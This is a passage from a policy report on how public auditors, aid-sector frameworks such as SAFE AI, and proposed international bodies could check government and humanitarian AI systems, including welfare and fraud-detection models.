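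*New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) describes the AI inventory that the state published in December 2025. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported any AI that could directly affect the public, and they listed 19 programs in total. The Department of Motor Vehicles left out the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. The comptroller had just audited that department and mentioned its facial recognition in a newspaper article, which is summarised in NYPPL's *New York State needs better oversight of government Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The inventory also omitted the chatbots that at least seven county social services departments use to cope with calls about changes to benefits.

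The state's technology office revised its AI policy in March 2025 in response to the comptroller's findings, shortly before the report came out. This supports the case for audits, since the prospect of publication may have prompted the change. In June 2026, however, the office removed the policy's requirement that certain agencies assess risks jointly with it, and agencies now assess their own tools largely alone.

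New York City has moved slowly as well. DiNapoli's first audit of the city, published in 2023, covered 2019 to 2022 and sampled agencies including the police, the schools and child protection. In a follow-up in August 2026, his office reported that the city had only partially implemented each of the audit's three recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city had still not set requirements for approving AI tools or finished procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

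New York City had convened a steering committee and begun to develop a risk assessment process. But Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that some of these assessments were voluntary and that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Separately, the city council has passed laws that require an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate such tools and take complaints from the public. The city was due to create the office by June 2026 and has budgeted for six positions.

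Auditors elsewhere have found similar gaps. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that the country's tax office had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of its AI models. The tax office had 43 AI models of its own in production in May 2024, and it agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations. In New South Wales, state auditors examined ten agencies' use of AI and found that all ten kept a register of it but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. Lithuania's auditors concluded in *Management of artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2025) that most institutions do not identify the risks of AI.

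Twelve European audit offices, including those of Albania and Switzerland, also examined how well their governments had prepared for AI and published the results in EUROSAI's *2026 Parallel Audit on AI* (2026). Britain's National Audit Office has issued a guide with questions to help the audit and risk committees of public bodies oversee AI, as described in Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*. The guide does not provide for outside auditors to examine AI models.

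Most of this work concerns policies, lists and risk assessments, which later audits will need. Audit offices could use their legal powers to sample refused claims and count the mistakes, but they have mostly used them to ask for paperwork. The Dutch audit of 2022 came closest to examining particular systems, but its published findings are mainly about controls.

### Internal review in US federal agencies

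The United States has more detailed rules for government AI than most countries, but it leaves agencies to check themselves. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set out minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in April 2025. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president. His memo, which officials usually call M-25-21, replaced one from the Biden administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to the same decade of advocacy by campaigners, companies and academics.

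AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that this includes AI used to decide on benefits or to detect fraud against government services. Before using such a system, an agency must:

- test it in a way that reflects real-world outcomes
- assess its purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights
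- have an independent reviewer examine that assessment
- get a signature from an official who accepts the risk

Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If a supplier will not share its code or model, the agency can query the system and study the outputs. It can also give the supplier test data and get back the results, but then it must trust the supplier to run the test honestly.

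The independent reviewer works inside the agency, so the review is a first-party check. The only condition for independence is that the reviewer did not help develop the system. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk, but the memo gives the reviewer no veto. Agencies must publish summaries of any waivers and of any decisions that a system presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact. The memo does not require them to publish the assessments.

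Agencies can also avoid the requirements in several ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive them if meeting them would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Limited pilots are exempt. An agency can argue that an output is not a principal basis for its decisions, as DWP might say of a model that only picks which requests an employee checks. The definition of AI also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so the requirements probably wouldn't have applied to Robodebt's income averaging.

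Agencies had a year to bring their AI systems into compliance or stop using them. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline, 3 April 2026. The Department of Labor said that it had paused or discontinued every system that did not comply. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems already in use and retired or pulled back four others. NASA had not completed the independent review of its one high-impact system. The Department of Energy relabelled two of its systems as not high-impact, which exempted them. Five departments, including Justice and Health and Human Services, had posted no update and did not answer.

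Homeland Security, one of the five, published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a system for checking travellers' identity without giving a reason, and had erased what it had written about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had moved a number plate reader back to "pilot", although the department said the tool had been operational since September 2025.

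The same agency also retired a model it had used since 2019 to score how likely immigrants were to abscond. The memo may have contributed to that decision, but the inventory does not establish the reason.

These rules have produced more public information than New York's inventory did, and some agencies have evidently put substantial work into complying. But outsiders can only read what the agencies write about themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, would be an obvious choice to check those accounts. When it reviewed an earlier set of AI inventories, it recommended that 15 agencies correct or complete theirs.

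### Audits with sanctions in Brazil

The best evidence that government auditors can change officials' behaviour comes from audits of municipal spending in Brazil, not audits of algorithms. In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, began to choose municipalities by public lottery and audit how they spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two in each place, examining accounts, inspecting building works and checking that services had reached people. The CGU published every report and sent it to the federal police, prosecutors and the local judiciary, among others.

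Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the lottery as a natural experiment. Of the 1,949 municipalities audited, 14% had come up more than once. Within each later lottery, the researchers compared places with an earlier audit to places facing their first. In simplified form, they estimated:

log(corrupt acts found) = α + β × (audited before) + controls + state effect + lottery effect + error

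Using audits from 2006 to 2013, researchers found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts in municipalities that had been audited before than in those that had not. The municipalities were chosen by lottery, so the auditors could not have skewed the comparison by returning to the worst offenders.

Legal risk seems to explain most of this. An audit raised the chance of a later police operation or conviction of a mayor by about 20%, from a low base. In the researchers' model of mayors' behaviour, the threat of legal costs accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption, and elections matter much less. Where a municipality had a local AM radio station to carry the news, each additional audited neighbour also reduced its own corruption by 7.5%.

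The result for mismanagement is more relevant to AI. Auditors classed mismanagement, such as badly completed documents and poor storage, separately from corruption, and an earlier audit had no detectable effect on it. The estimate was a fall of about 2%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 10% fall to a 6% rise, including an effect as large as the one on corruption. Still, mismanagement was not associated with later legal action, so officials had less to fear from it.

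Audits of government AI mostly uncover faults such as missing registers, incomplete assessments and poor access controls, and mayors do not go to prison for these. The Brazilian study is good evidence for audits that can lead to prosecution, but much weaker evidence for those that end in recommendations.

The CGU is closer to a second-party auditor than to a state audit office in the usual sense, because it belongs to the federal government and audits money that the federal government hands out. Its credibility came instead from hiring auditors through competitive examinations, paying them high salaries, having them work in teams and using a lottery to decide where they went.

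An audit office could adapt Brazil's audit lottery by examining the riskiest algorithms and also drawing a few at random each year. No agency could then be sure that an obscure model would escape audit. Avis and colleagues contrast Brazil with Puerto Rico, where mayors could predict audits and the reduction in corruption later faded.

### Where public auditors fall short

State audit offices can examine only a small share of the systems in use. At nine algorithms a year, the Netherlands Court of Audit would need 48 years to audit the 433 AI systems it counted in 2024. It would make sense to start with the most dangerous, but agencies can also build new systems faster than the court can audit them. Hiring more technical auditors would be difficult. Twelve European audit offices found that a shortage of specialists was holding back AI in the public sector, according to the National Audit Office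 of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026), and audit offices presumably compete for the same people.

Audits also tend to come late. If a New York City agency introduced a harmful tool in early 2019, the comptroller's first report would have appeared about four years later and his follow-up after seven. By then the people it harmed may have lost their homes, and the agency may have replaced the software. A check before launch, such as the pre-deployment testing in M-25-21, could prevent such harm.

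An auditor's recommendations generally do not bind anyone. In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. Legislators do not always step in. After Rotterdam's court of audit warned in 2021 about the city's welfare fraud model, a member of parliament raised the wider use of algorithms by local governments, but the interior minister decided against a national investigation, according to Compact.

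Agencies can withhold information even from an auditor with the power to demand it. In September 2026 GAO published an 18-month audit of how DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had handled data at six agencies. Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reported that four of them gave incomplete information and that Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration did not engage. Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*. GAO could not establish how much access DOGE had or whether it had followed security rules. The audit covered data security, not AI models, but an agency could obstruct an audit of a fraud model in the same way. So far, only Veterans Affairs' own statement supports the claim that its 90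 high-impact AI systems comply with M-25-21.

GAO could at least publish a report that named the agencies. In an authoritarian state, the president may appoint the chief auditor, cut the budget or keep the findings secret, and a parliament under the president's control will not ask awkward questions. An audit office in that position may have full legal powers and still approve any system the government runs. Its approval could do harm if donors or aid agencies took it for an independent judgement.

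Many people who depend on aid live in such countries or have fled them. To audit a biometric register of refugees, a host government's auditors might need access to the fingerprints and identities in it, which some refugees have good reason to keep from any government.

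## The case for a shared audit body for aid agencies

Aid agencies need auditors who can work across borders and whom refugees have no reason to fear. Three organisations want the aid sector to have its own audit body: the CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication in crises; the Alan Turing Institute; and Humanitarian AI Advisory, a consultancy. In May 2026 they published the Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI (SAFE AI). Agencies can follow the framework now, and the independent auditor would come later.

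### Why agencies might share an auditor

McElhinney and colleagues start from the premise that no agency can verify its own claims. This supports outside audits but not specifically a shared audit body, since an accredited private firm could also carry them out.

The argument from cost applies more specifically to a shared body. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) cites industry estimates from May 2025 that one thorough engagement for one agency takes six weeks and costs £100,000 to £150,000. A local charity that hands out cash in two districts could not pay that. If each agency had to pay for its own audit, large agencies could win donors' trust while small ones fell further behind.

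A shared body could examine a product once for the dozen agencies that use it. But a model that works for one population can fail for another, so the body would still have to test each system where the agency uses it, which limits the savings.

McElhinney and her co-authors also argue that the main global frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles, were not written for wars and disasters. In a crisis, half the people in a district may move within a month, and a model trained on last year's survey no longer fits those who remain. Several agencies may also process the same refugee's data. If each agency has its own standard, neither the refugee nor a donor can compare the agencies.

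One argument made to agencies for shared assurance should worry affected people. It is that shared assurance would spread accountability, so that when something went wrong, the question would shift from "Why did you do this?" to "Did you follow the standard?" That would reassure an agency's lawyers, but a family that has lost its food ration needs to know why the agency did it.

### The immunities of UN agencies

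Several of the largest aid agencies belong to the UN, and national regulators have little power over them. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, the UN is immune from legal process unless it waives its immunity in a particular case. Its premises and documents are inviolable, and its property is immune from search, wherever that property is and whoever holds it. A similar 1947 treaty protects specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization.

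Suppose a refugee believes an aid agency has matched her fingerprints to someone else's file. A data protection authority may be able to order a charity to hand over the records of the match, but it can only ask UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, because the UN has legal immunity. The authority can regulate a private company that hosts UNHCR's records, but the UN can argue that the data is still immune. The same immunity limits state audit offices.

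Immunity also protects refugees. Without it, a government that wanted to find its opponents could send inspectors to read the register, so abolishing immunity would be a dangerous way to get UN agencies audited. An agency can instead agree to be audited, and donors can make such an agreement a condition of funding. A shared body would depend on these agreements because it would have no legal powers.

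### Tiers, stages and gates

*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of AI into three tiers by risk. The details here come from the May version, which CDAC replaced with version 1.2 in August.

| Tier | Typical use | Expected time | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | Internal advice that staff can easily reverse | 1 to 2 days | First part of an impact assessment; short Transparency Card |
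| 2, enhanced | AI influences targeting or priorities, with human oversight | 1 to 2 weeks | Full impact assessment and card; technical assurance; some design work with affected people |
| 3, high-risk | AI directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Varies | As for Tier 2, with full co-design, continuous monitoring and probably independent specialists |

Each agency chooses its own tier. A proxy means test could belong in Tier 2, because an official approves the list, or in Tier 3, because the formula largely determines who gets cash. McElhinney and her co-authors tell agencies to pick the higher tier when they are uncertain, but an agency in a hurry has a reason to decide that the lower one applies. The expected time for Tier 2 also looks too short, because a thorough outside engagement alone takes six weeks.

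An AI project then goes through four stages, each with a "decision gate" at which the agency can stop it:

1. **Problem definition.** Staff and affected people describe the problem without mentioning AI, then ask whether AI is the right tool. An impact assessment decides whether the project goes ahead.
2. **Design.** The team identifies risks, chooses the data and type of model, and agrees what the system must never do. A second impact assessment follows, with outside technical, legal or protection experts for Tiers 2 and 3.
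3. **Development.** The agency buys or builds the system and tests it, in the higher tiers with affected people. Before launch, it records how well the system performs and names a person with the power to switch it off.
4. **Deployment and monitoring.** The agency keeps checking the system for as long as it runs. This gate never closes.

The team that builds the system should not approve it. Agencies should also pause, redesign or stop if they cannot fix certain problems, such as people having no way to challenge a decision, nobody being clearly responsible, or donor pressure being the main reason for using AI. Another such problem is a disproportionate impact on people who cannot opt out. A strict reading of this condition could rule out most targeting models, since hungry people can rarely opt out of the only aid available.

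The Transparency Card is the main record. Its six sections cover:

- the system's purpose and suppliers
- the humanitarian context and the risks
- the data, model and test results
- deployment and monitoring
- community engagement, oversight and redress
- the history of versions and decisions

The agency publishes the card before launch and updates it after every review or incident. To test whether the card is accessible, McElhinney and her co-authors sensibly suggest asking whether a frontline worker could share it with someone during a routine conversation.

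### Seven domains and five outcomes

After launch, the agency reviews the system in seven domains, which come from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The tools document gives these minimum intervals for Tiers 2 and 3:

| Domain | What the agency checks | Minimum interval |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and reliability | Accuracy for each group, compared with the level at launch | 3 months, with continuous tracking |
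| Safety | Whether staff can overrule the system, and do | 3 months |
| Security and resilience | Access controls, logs and the supplier's obligations | 6 months |
| Fairness | Results and complaints by group | 3 months, with an independent bias audit every year |
| Privacy | Whether the use of data still matches people's consent | 6 months |
| Explainability | Whether frontline staff can explain the outputs | Each scheduled review |
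| Accountability and transparency | Whether the named person is still in post and complaints reach decision-makers | Each scheduled review |

The two SAFE AI documents differ slightly. In the main framework, high-volume or public-facing systems in Tiers 2 and 3 need a review of all seven domains, including security and privacy, every three months, while low-volume internal systems in Tier 1 need one every six months. Staff should read the outputs and logs of generative AI, and of AI agents that act on their own, every month, whatever the tier.

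The system needs an immediate review after a supplier's update, a new wave of displacement or a run of complaints, or if staff seem to be using it for decisions outside its purpose. An agency should also be suspicious if it never finds any problems, because its staff may not be reporting them.

A review ends in one of five outcomes:

- continue without change
- adjust how staff use the system, for example by retraining them to overrule it
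- send the problem to the supplier, and hold back full use until someone independent has verified the repair
- pause the system and tell affected people
- shut it down

SAFE AI is more concrete than most AI governance documents, and an auditor could check whether an agency had followed each part of it. But it lets each agency choose its own measures and decide what result is acceptable. Two agencies could both report accuracy within their thresholds while one left out twice as many poor families as the other. Their cards would look alike, so a donor comparing them could reach the wrong conclusion.

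### An auditor that does not exist yet

Everything described so far is part of what the designers call Phase 1. They deny that it is self-assessment, because outsiders write the standard and agencies keep their evidence in a form that others can inspect. But they acknowledge that in Phase 1 agencies monitor themselves, approve their own systems and decide whether to continue. This makes it a first-party check, though it should leave better records than most. Phase 1 gives agencies no certificate, and the framework creates no binding obligations.

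The records would still be valuable, because an auditor who didn't know how well a system worked at launch could not tell whether it had got worse. Tech Policy Press cites studies in which 82% of nonprofits used AI but fewer than 10% had formal policies on it.

Phase 2 would add the independent auditor, which would be separate from the agencies it audits and accountable to sector-wide standards rather than to the organisation paying for the audit. Organisations in the Global South would use it free of charge, and others would pay a fraction of what an audit costs them now. Its designers also plan to develop sector-wide standards in Phase 2, and these could supply the missing pass marks.

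In May they said Phase 2 was being developed in consultation with donors and a consortium. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI*, the project's website, still calls independent assurance "the next step" and lists no funder, budget or opening date. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) paid for the framework, and two FCDO directors write in the foreword that independent assurance will make it enforceable. They ask other donors to invest but do not promise money for the auditor.

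### Auditors that agencies already have

Aid agencies already undergo several kinds of audit. The closest model for a shared body is verification against the Core Humanitarian Standard (CHS), a set of commitments to people affected by crises, such as welcoming complaints and acting on them. The CHS Alliance manages the verification scheme. CHS Alliance's *Accountability in Action* counts 194 organisations that had completed verification by December 2025:

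| Type of verification | Organisations | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 112 | The organisation itself; the CHS Alliance reviews the process |
| Independent verification | 35 | An outside auditor, who looks for progress towards the standard |
| Certification | 47 | An outside auditor, who decides whether the organisation meets the standard |

The outside auditor is HQAI, the Humanitarian Quality Assurance Initiative. Its auditors read documents, interview staff, visit a sample of projects and ask aid recipients for their views. HQAI then publishes a report. A certified organisation has an audit every year and loses its certificate, at least temporarily, if the auditors find a major failure.

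The Humanitarian Quality Assurance Initiative audits processes and controls, so its certificates have the same limit as ISO certificates for AI management. An auditor checking an agency against the Core Humanitarian Standard could find out whether families know how to complain about a targeting list, but the standard does not require a test of how many poor families the formula behind the list has missed.

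Even so, adding AI to CHS audits may be the quickest way to get a shared auditor. HQAI already visits projects, and 12 donors require or formally request use of the CHS. The FCDO accepts CHS certification as part of its checks on partners. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, has planned a pilot to do something similar for its pooled funds, through which several donors finance local work. McElhinney and her co-authors criticize pooled funds for setting no conditions on AI. HQAI could help close that gap if it hired people who can test models.

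The European Commission also relies on outside auditors to assess its humanitarian partners. Charities need an assessment to get a partnership certificate, and UN agencies go through a "pillar assessment" of areas including internal controls, procurement and the protection of personal data. The auditors follow the Commission's terms of reference, which makes this closer to a second-party check. It lets a funder ask a UN agency questions that no national regulator could force it to answer. But the auditors assess the agency's rules and controls, not how accurately a formula ranks households.

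UN agencies have internal auditors too, who can see files that immunity keeps from everyone else. The Office of Internal Oversight Services audits UNHCR, and the World Food Programme has its own inspector general. In 2017 the inspector general's *Internal Audit of Beneficiary Management* found weaknesses in how the programme protected data about the people it feeds. Internal auditors can find and publish uncomfortable facts about an agency, but they belong to the organisation they audit.

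Under the UN's "single audit principle", only its internal auditors and the external auditors its member states appoint may audit it. A shared body would need an exception, or it could lend its specialists to the internal auditors, which would be easier to arrange but less independent.

### Whether verification improves aid

The two organisations behind CHS verification have studied whether it works. Their interim report, the *HQAI & CHS Alliance Impact Study* (2024), used self-assessments from 104 organisations and 89 audit reports on 43 others, 26 of them certified and 17 independently verified. The researchers tracked each audited organisation's scores from one audit to the next. They also tested whether scores correlated with progress through the audit cycle, controlling for characteristics such as size and resources.

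Scores rose from audit to audit. Certified organisations scored higher on average, but independently verified ones improved faster. An organisation's size, location and resources made no significant difference, which is encouraging for small local groups.

The study cannot establish that the audits caused the improvement. Every organisation in it had chosen some form of verification, so it has no comparison group of unverified agencies. None had repeated its self-assessment, so it could not compare progress under outside audits with progress under self-assessment. Agencies may have improved because their donors became stricter or because their managers, who already wanted an audit, were already making changes.

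The scores reflect auditors' judgements of how well an organisation meets the CHS, and the organisation has had time to learn how to satisfy those auditors. The scores do not show whether more hungry people got food. Two of the report's three authors also had ties to HQAI, one as a registered auditor and the other as a quality assurance officer.

Organisations that assessed themselves generally scored higher than audited organisations did at their first audit, a finding relevant to Phase 1 of SAFE AI. The self-assessed organisations may have been better, and the two scoring scales differ slightly. But the self-assessments relied on staff perceptions, while HQAI's auditors compared several sources. The researchers suggest that this closer scrutiny could explain the gap. Agencies may be similarly generous when they grade their own AI systems.

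All three groups scored lowest on the commitment about complaints. Certified organisations improved most on it, but it remains a weak point across the sector. An agency that handles ordinary complaints badly is unlikely to do better when a family asks why a formula ranked them too low.

### When an update brings in AI

Nobody can audit a system that the agency doesn't know it has. In March 2026 Access Now, a digital rights group, published research by Giulio Coppi on how aid agencies buy technology. *Governance, procurement and the frontline*, CDAC Network's account of a panel in Geneva, summarises Coppi's finding that AI usually enters an agency when a supplier updates its software, a cloud contract comes up for renewal or a new feature is on by default, and rarely because someone decided to adopt it.

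In one of Coppi's cases, an organisation ran a helpline chatbot that followed fixed rules. A routine update from the supplier turned it into an AI system, and the organisation had to shut the service down. Updates have also added AI to systems for processing asylum claims, without a public tender. The staff who govern these systems often cannot read the contracts.

This is a problem for SAFE AI, because its first two gates assume that somebody proposes to use AI. The chatbot would have bypassed both. An update should trigger an immediate review, but the agency can only start one if it learns what the update changed.

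An audit therefore depends on the contract signed before it. Vota (2026), in *Our Current Procurement Systems Buy Trucks, Not AI Software*, argues that aid organisations lose control of algorithmic systems at procurement, and that almost nobody is reforming the procurement process. An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. Afterwards, the supplier can refuse to show its logs, and leaving the contract may be too expensive.

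Under SAFE AI, a right-to-audit clause should cover:

- the model's documentation
- where the training data came from
- the system's logs
- records of its performance

The right should last for the whole contract and a set period afterwards, so that an auditor can still investigate harm discovered late. For Tiers 2 and 3, the contract should also set how often audits happen and allow the agency to share findings with a sector-wide body. Suppliers should have to announce changes to the model, and for high-risk systems the agency should be able to delay an update until it has assessed the effects. With these last two terms, the organisation with the chatbot could have kept the old version running while it decided what to do.

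Agencies need these clauses now, even though the shared auditor does not exist yet. If an agency signs a five-year contract without them in 2026 and the auditor opens in 2028, the supplier could keep the auditor out until 2031.

McElhinney and her co-authors advise agencies to walk away from a supplier that refuses such terms. A small charity will struggle to do this, because a few cloud companies control much of the infrastructure the sector relies on and have little reason to negotiate with it alone. Agencies would do better to bargain together, as the framework also suggests, and a shared body could draft one clause for all of them. Coppi's panel proposed that agencies publish their contracts, which would at least show small charities what terms larger ones had obtained.

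An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, needs a different approach because there is often no supplier to sign a clause. The agency can show an auditor the model itself but may know little about how it was trained.

### Cost, donors and affected people

Critics can fairly ask why agencies should pay for audits while people go hungry. According to ReliefWeb, the FCDO's humanitarian director, Matthew Wyatt, said at an FCDO-hosted meeting in March 2025 that 300 million people needed lifesaving support and that the system would reach only 100 million. At the estimated price, 50 thorough audits a year would cost £5 million to £7.5 million. A shared body would reduce that cost, but SAFE AI's designers have not published a budget showing by how much.

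The money is easier to justify if the auditor concentrates on Tier 3. A faulty formula can send millions of pounds of aid to the wrong families, which is more serious than an office assistant summarising meetings badly. HQAI already subsidises small organisations, and Sida, Sweden's aid agency, will cover up to 80% of the cost of CHS certification for its partners.

Subsidies do make a shared body dependent on its donors. At the end of 2024, the CHS Alliance launched CHS LOCALED, a network of peer assessors who would help organisations meet the standard. It had to stop the programme within months because the United States cut its aid budget. An AI auditor with one main funder could disappear just as quickly, leaving nobody to audit the agencies' cards.

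Donors might also control what the auditor looks at. The FCDO paid for SAFE AI and hosted its soft launch. One of the framework's five authors, Sarah Spencer, is now deputy head of the FCDO's international technology department. At the launch, Wyatt said that AI had a significant role to play in identifying and supporting people in need. This doesn't mean that the FCDO dictated the text, and the framework warns agencies against adopting AI to please donors. But an auditor that relied on the FCDO could find it awkward to report that a system the FCDO had funded should never have been built.

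Donors are also the only outsiders with much influence over a UN agency, so a shared body needs their support. McElhinney and her co-authors want donors to ask for evidence at every step from proposal to monitoring and, where necessary, to make funding conditional on shutting down a harmful system. A reasonable compromise would be for many donors to pay into a common fund for several years at a time, with no say over which systems the auditor examines or what it publishes.

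The weakest part of the plan is the role of affected people, although the designers did consult them. McElhinney and colleagues report that the designers carried out fieldwork in Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp with FilmAid Kenya, a local organisation, and held discussions with local charities in East Africa. The designers also want agencies to pay people for their time in design workshops and to test systems in the languages people speak.

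The documents are much less clear about what affected people could decide. In one passage of the framework, communities have rights to "consultation and veto", but in the tools document, each agency decides whether communities can object to a decision at all. When a review ends, a senior member of the agency's staff has authority over all five outcomes. An agency could therefore keep the system running even after holding every workshop and recording every objection.

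The plan describes a Phase 2 auditor that acts "on behalf of the sector" but mentions no seats for people who receive aid. McElhinney and her co-authors call consultation "participation washing" when communities have no real decision-making authority. By that standard, the auditor they propose would need refugees and other aid recipients as paid, voting members of its board.

Choosing board members to represent aid recipients would be difficult, since recipients have no election in which to pick them, and a few members from one camp cannot speak for everyone else. A right to request an audit might do more for most recipients. If enough families complained that a formula had wrongly left them out, the auditor would have to investigate, whether or not the agency or its donors agreed.

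## The case for an international agency

A shared auditor for aid agencies could not examine a national benefits department, and a state audit office has no authority abroad. An international agency could in principle audit both aid agencies and benefits departments. But its supporters are thinking mostly of the world's most powerful AI models, so their proposals would need a lot of adapting to help someone whose claim was refused.

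### What its advocates want

A clear recent version of the case comes from Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. Simon Chesterman is a law professor in Singapore, Wendy Hall is a computer scientist in Southampton, and both were involved in the work of the UN's advisory body on AI. They give four reasons for an agency:

- AI is advancing faster than governments can pass laws or hire regulators.
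- National rules differ, while the same companies and models operate everywhere.
- AI companies ask for trust but resist outside scrutiny and liability.
- Most countries lack the computing power, data and expertise to shape the technology.

The last reason matters most for public services. A ministry in a small country may buy a fraud detection system from a foreign supplier and have no staff who can test it. If the state audit office cannot test it either, an international agency might provide the only competent outside check.

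The agency Chesterman and Hall propose would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments train regulators, and give governments a place to share information about the most dangerous risks. It would not license every model, and they do not propose that it inspect anyone. They would start with a coalition of willing countries, such as Britain, France, India and Singapore, because waiting for every government to agree "would mean paralysis". The United States and China could join later.

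In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about vulnerabilities and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, again called for a US-led forum, and Chesterman and Hall objected that he had left out the UN.

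The practical advantage of Altman's plan is that the countries that produce most leading models could agree on tests for them sooner than 190 governments could. But OpenAI has an obvious interest in how such a body would test its products. A government that only buys AI would also have little say, although the results would affect its citizens.

In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI, and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

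In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposes the most ambitious legal design. A treaty organisation would set binding standards for high-risk AI, including rules on algorithmic accountability, and monitor whether states comply. States would first sign a general convention and add duties later through protocols. An advisory council would give affected communities the same voice as developers and governments. Of all these proposals, Huang's could most easily extend to benefits systems, but it would also require governments to give up the most.

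### Geneva and Shanghai

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. The co-chairs saw four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises:

- Countries need the capacity to use AI well, as well as access to it.
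- Closing the divides between countries will take sustained investment.
- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter throughout a system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A new agency was not among them.

Governments also seem to agree little on human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law in their statements, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries) did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. To audit benefits systems, an agency would need a limit on how many people a system may wrongly refuse, and how unevenly, and these governments would struggle to agree on one.

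They came closer to agreement on access to technology. In consultations for the dialogue, governments put capacity-building first, while nearly every other group put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

The UN's new scientific panel on AI also published a preliminary report, which experts at a Brookings meeting credited with widening the UN's discussion from capacity-building to safety and security. But the General Assembly had asked the panel to inform policy without prescribing it, and gave it no power to examine anyone's AI systems. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. It has no mandate yet for a third session. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, observes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate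 AI.

China moved faster. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They included Russia, Brazil and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

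According to Magliveras's article-by-article reading of the agreement, WAICO is to match supply and demand for AI among its members, help them build capacity, align their rules and technical standards, support joint research and open-source work, and promote global governance. Inspection is not among these tasks. WAICO could still write standards that other auditors apply, but its funding rules would then need scrutiny. The agreement lets it accept money from companies if its council approves and the money does not distort its work. A supplier of welfare software could therefore help pay for the body that writes the standards for such software.

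Experts at the Brookings meeting described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a clear commitment. That criticism is fair so far, although the organisation does not legally exist yet. The experts also said that few African countries had joined, which is hard to reconcile with 10 of the 29 signatories being African.

### Four models for checks across borders

None of these bodies can inspect anything, but governments and industries already run international checks in other fields. Four of them could serve as models:

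| Model | What gets checked | Who consents | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A state's declarations about its nuclear material | The state, by treaty | The IAEA's board can report the state to the UN Security Council |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A state's aviation regulator | The state, as a member | ICAO publishes serious concerns, and other states may restrict the country's airlines |
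| World Health Organization (WHO) prequalification | A medicine and the sites that make and test it | The manufacturer, which applies | WHO removes the medicine from its list, and large buyers stop ordering it |
| ISO standards with mutual recognition | Usually an organisation's management system | The organisation, which hires a certifier | The certifier withdraws the certificate |

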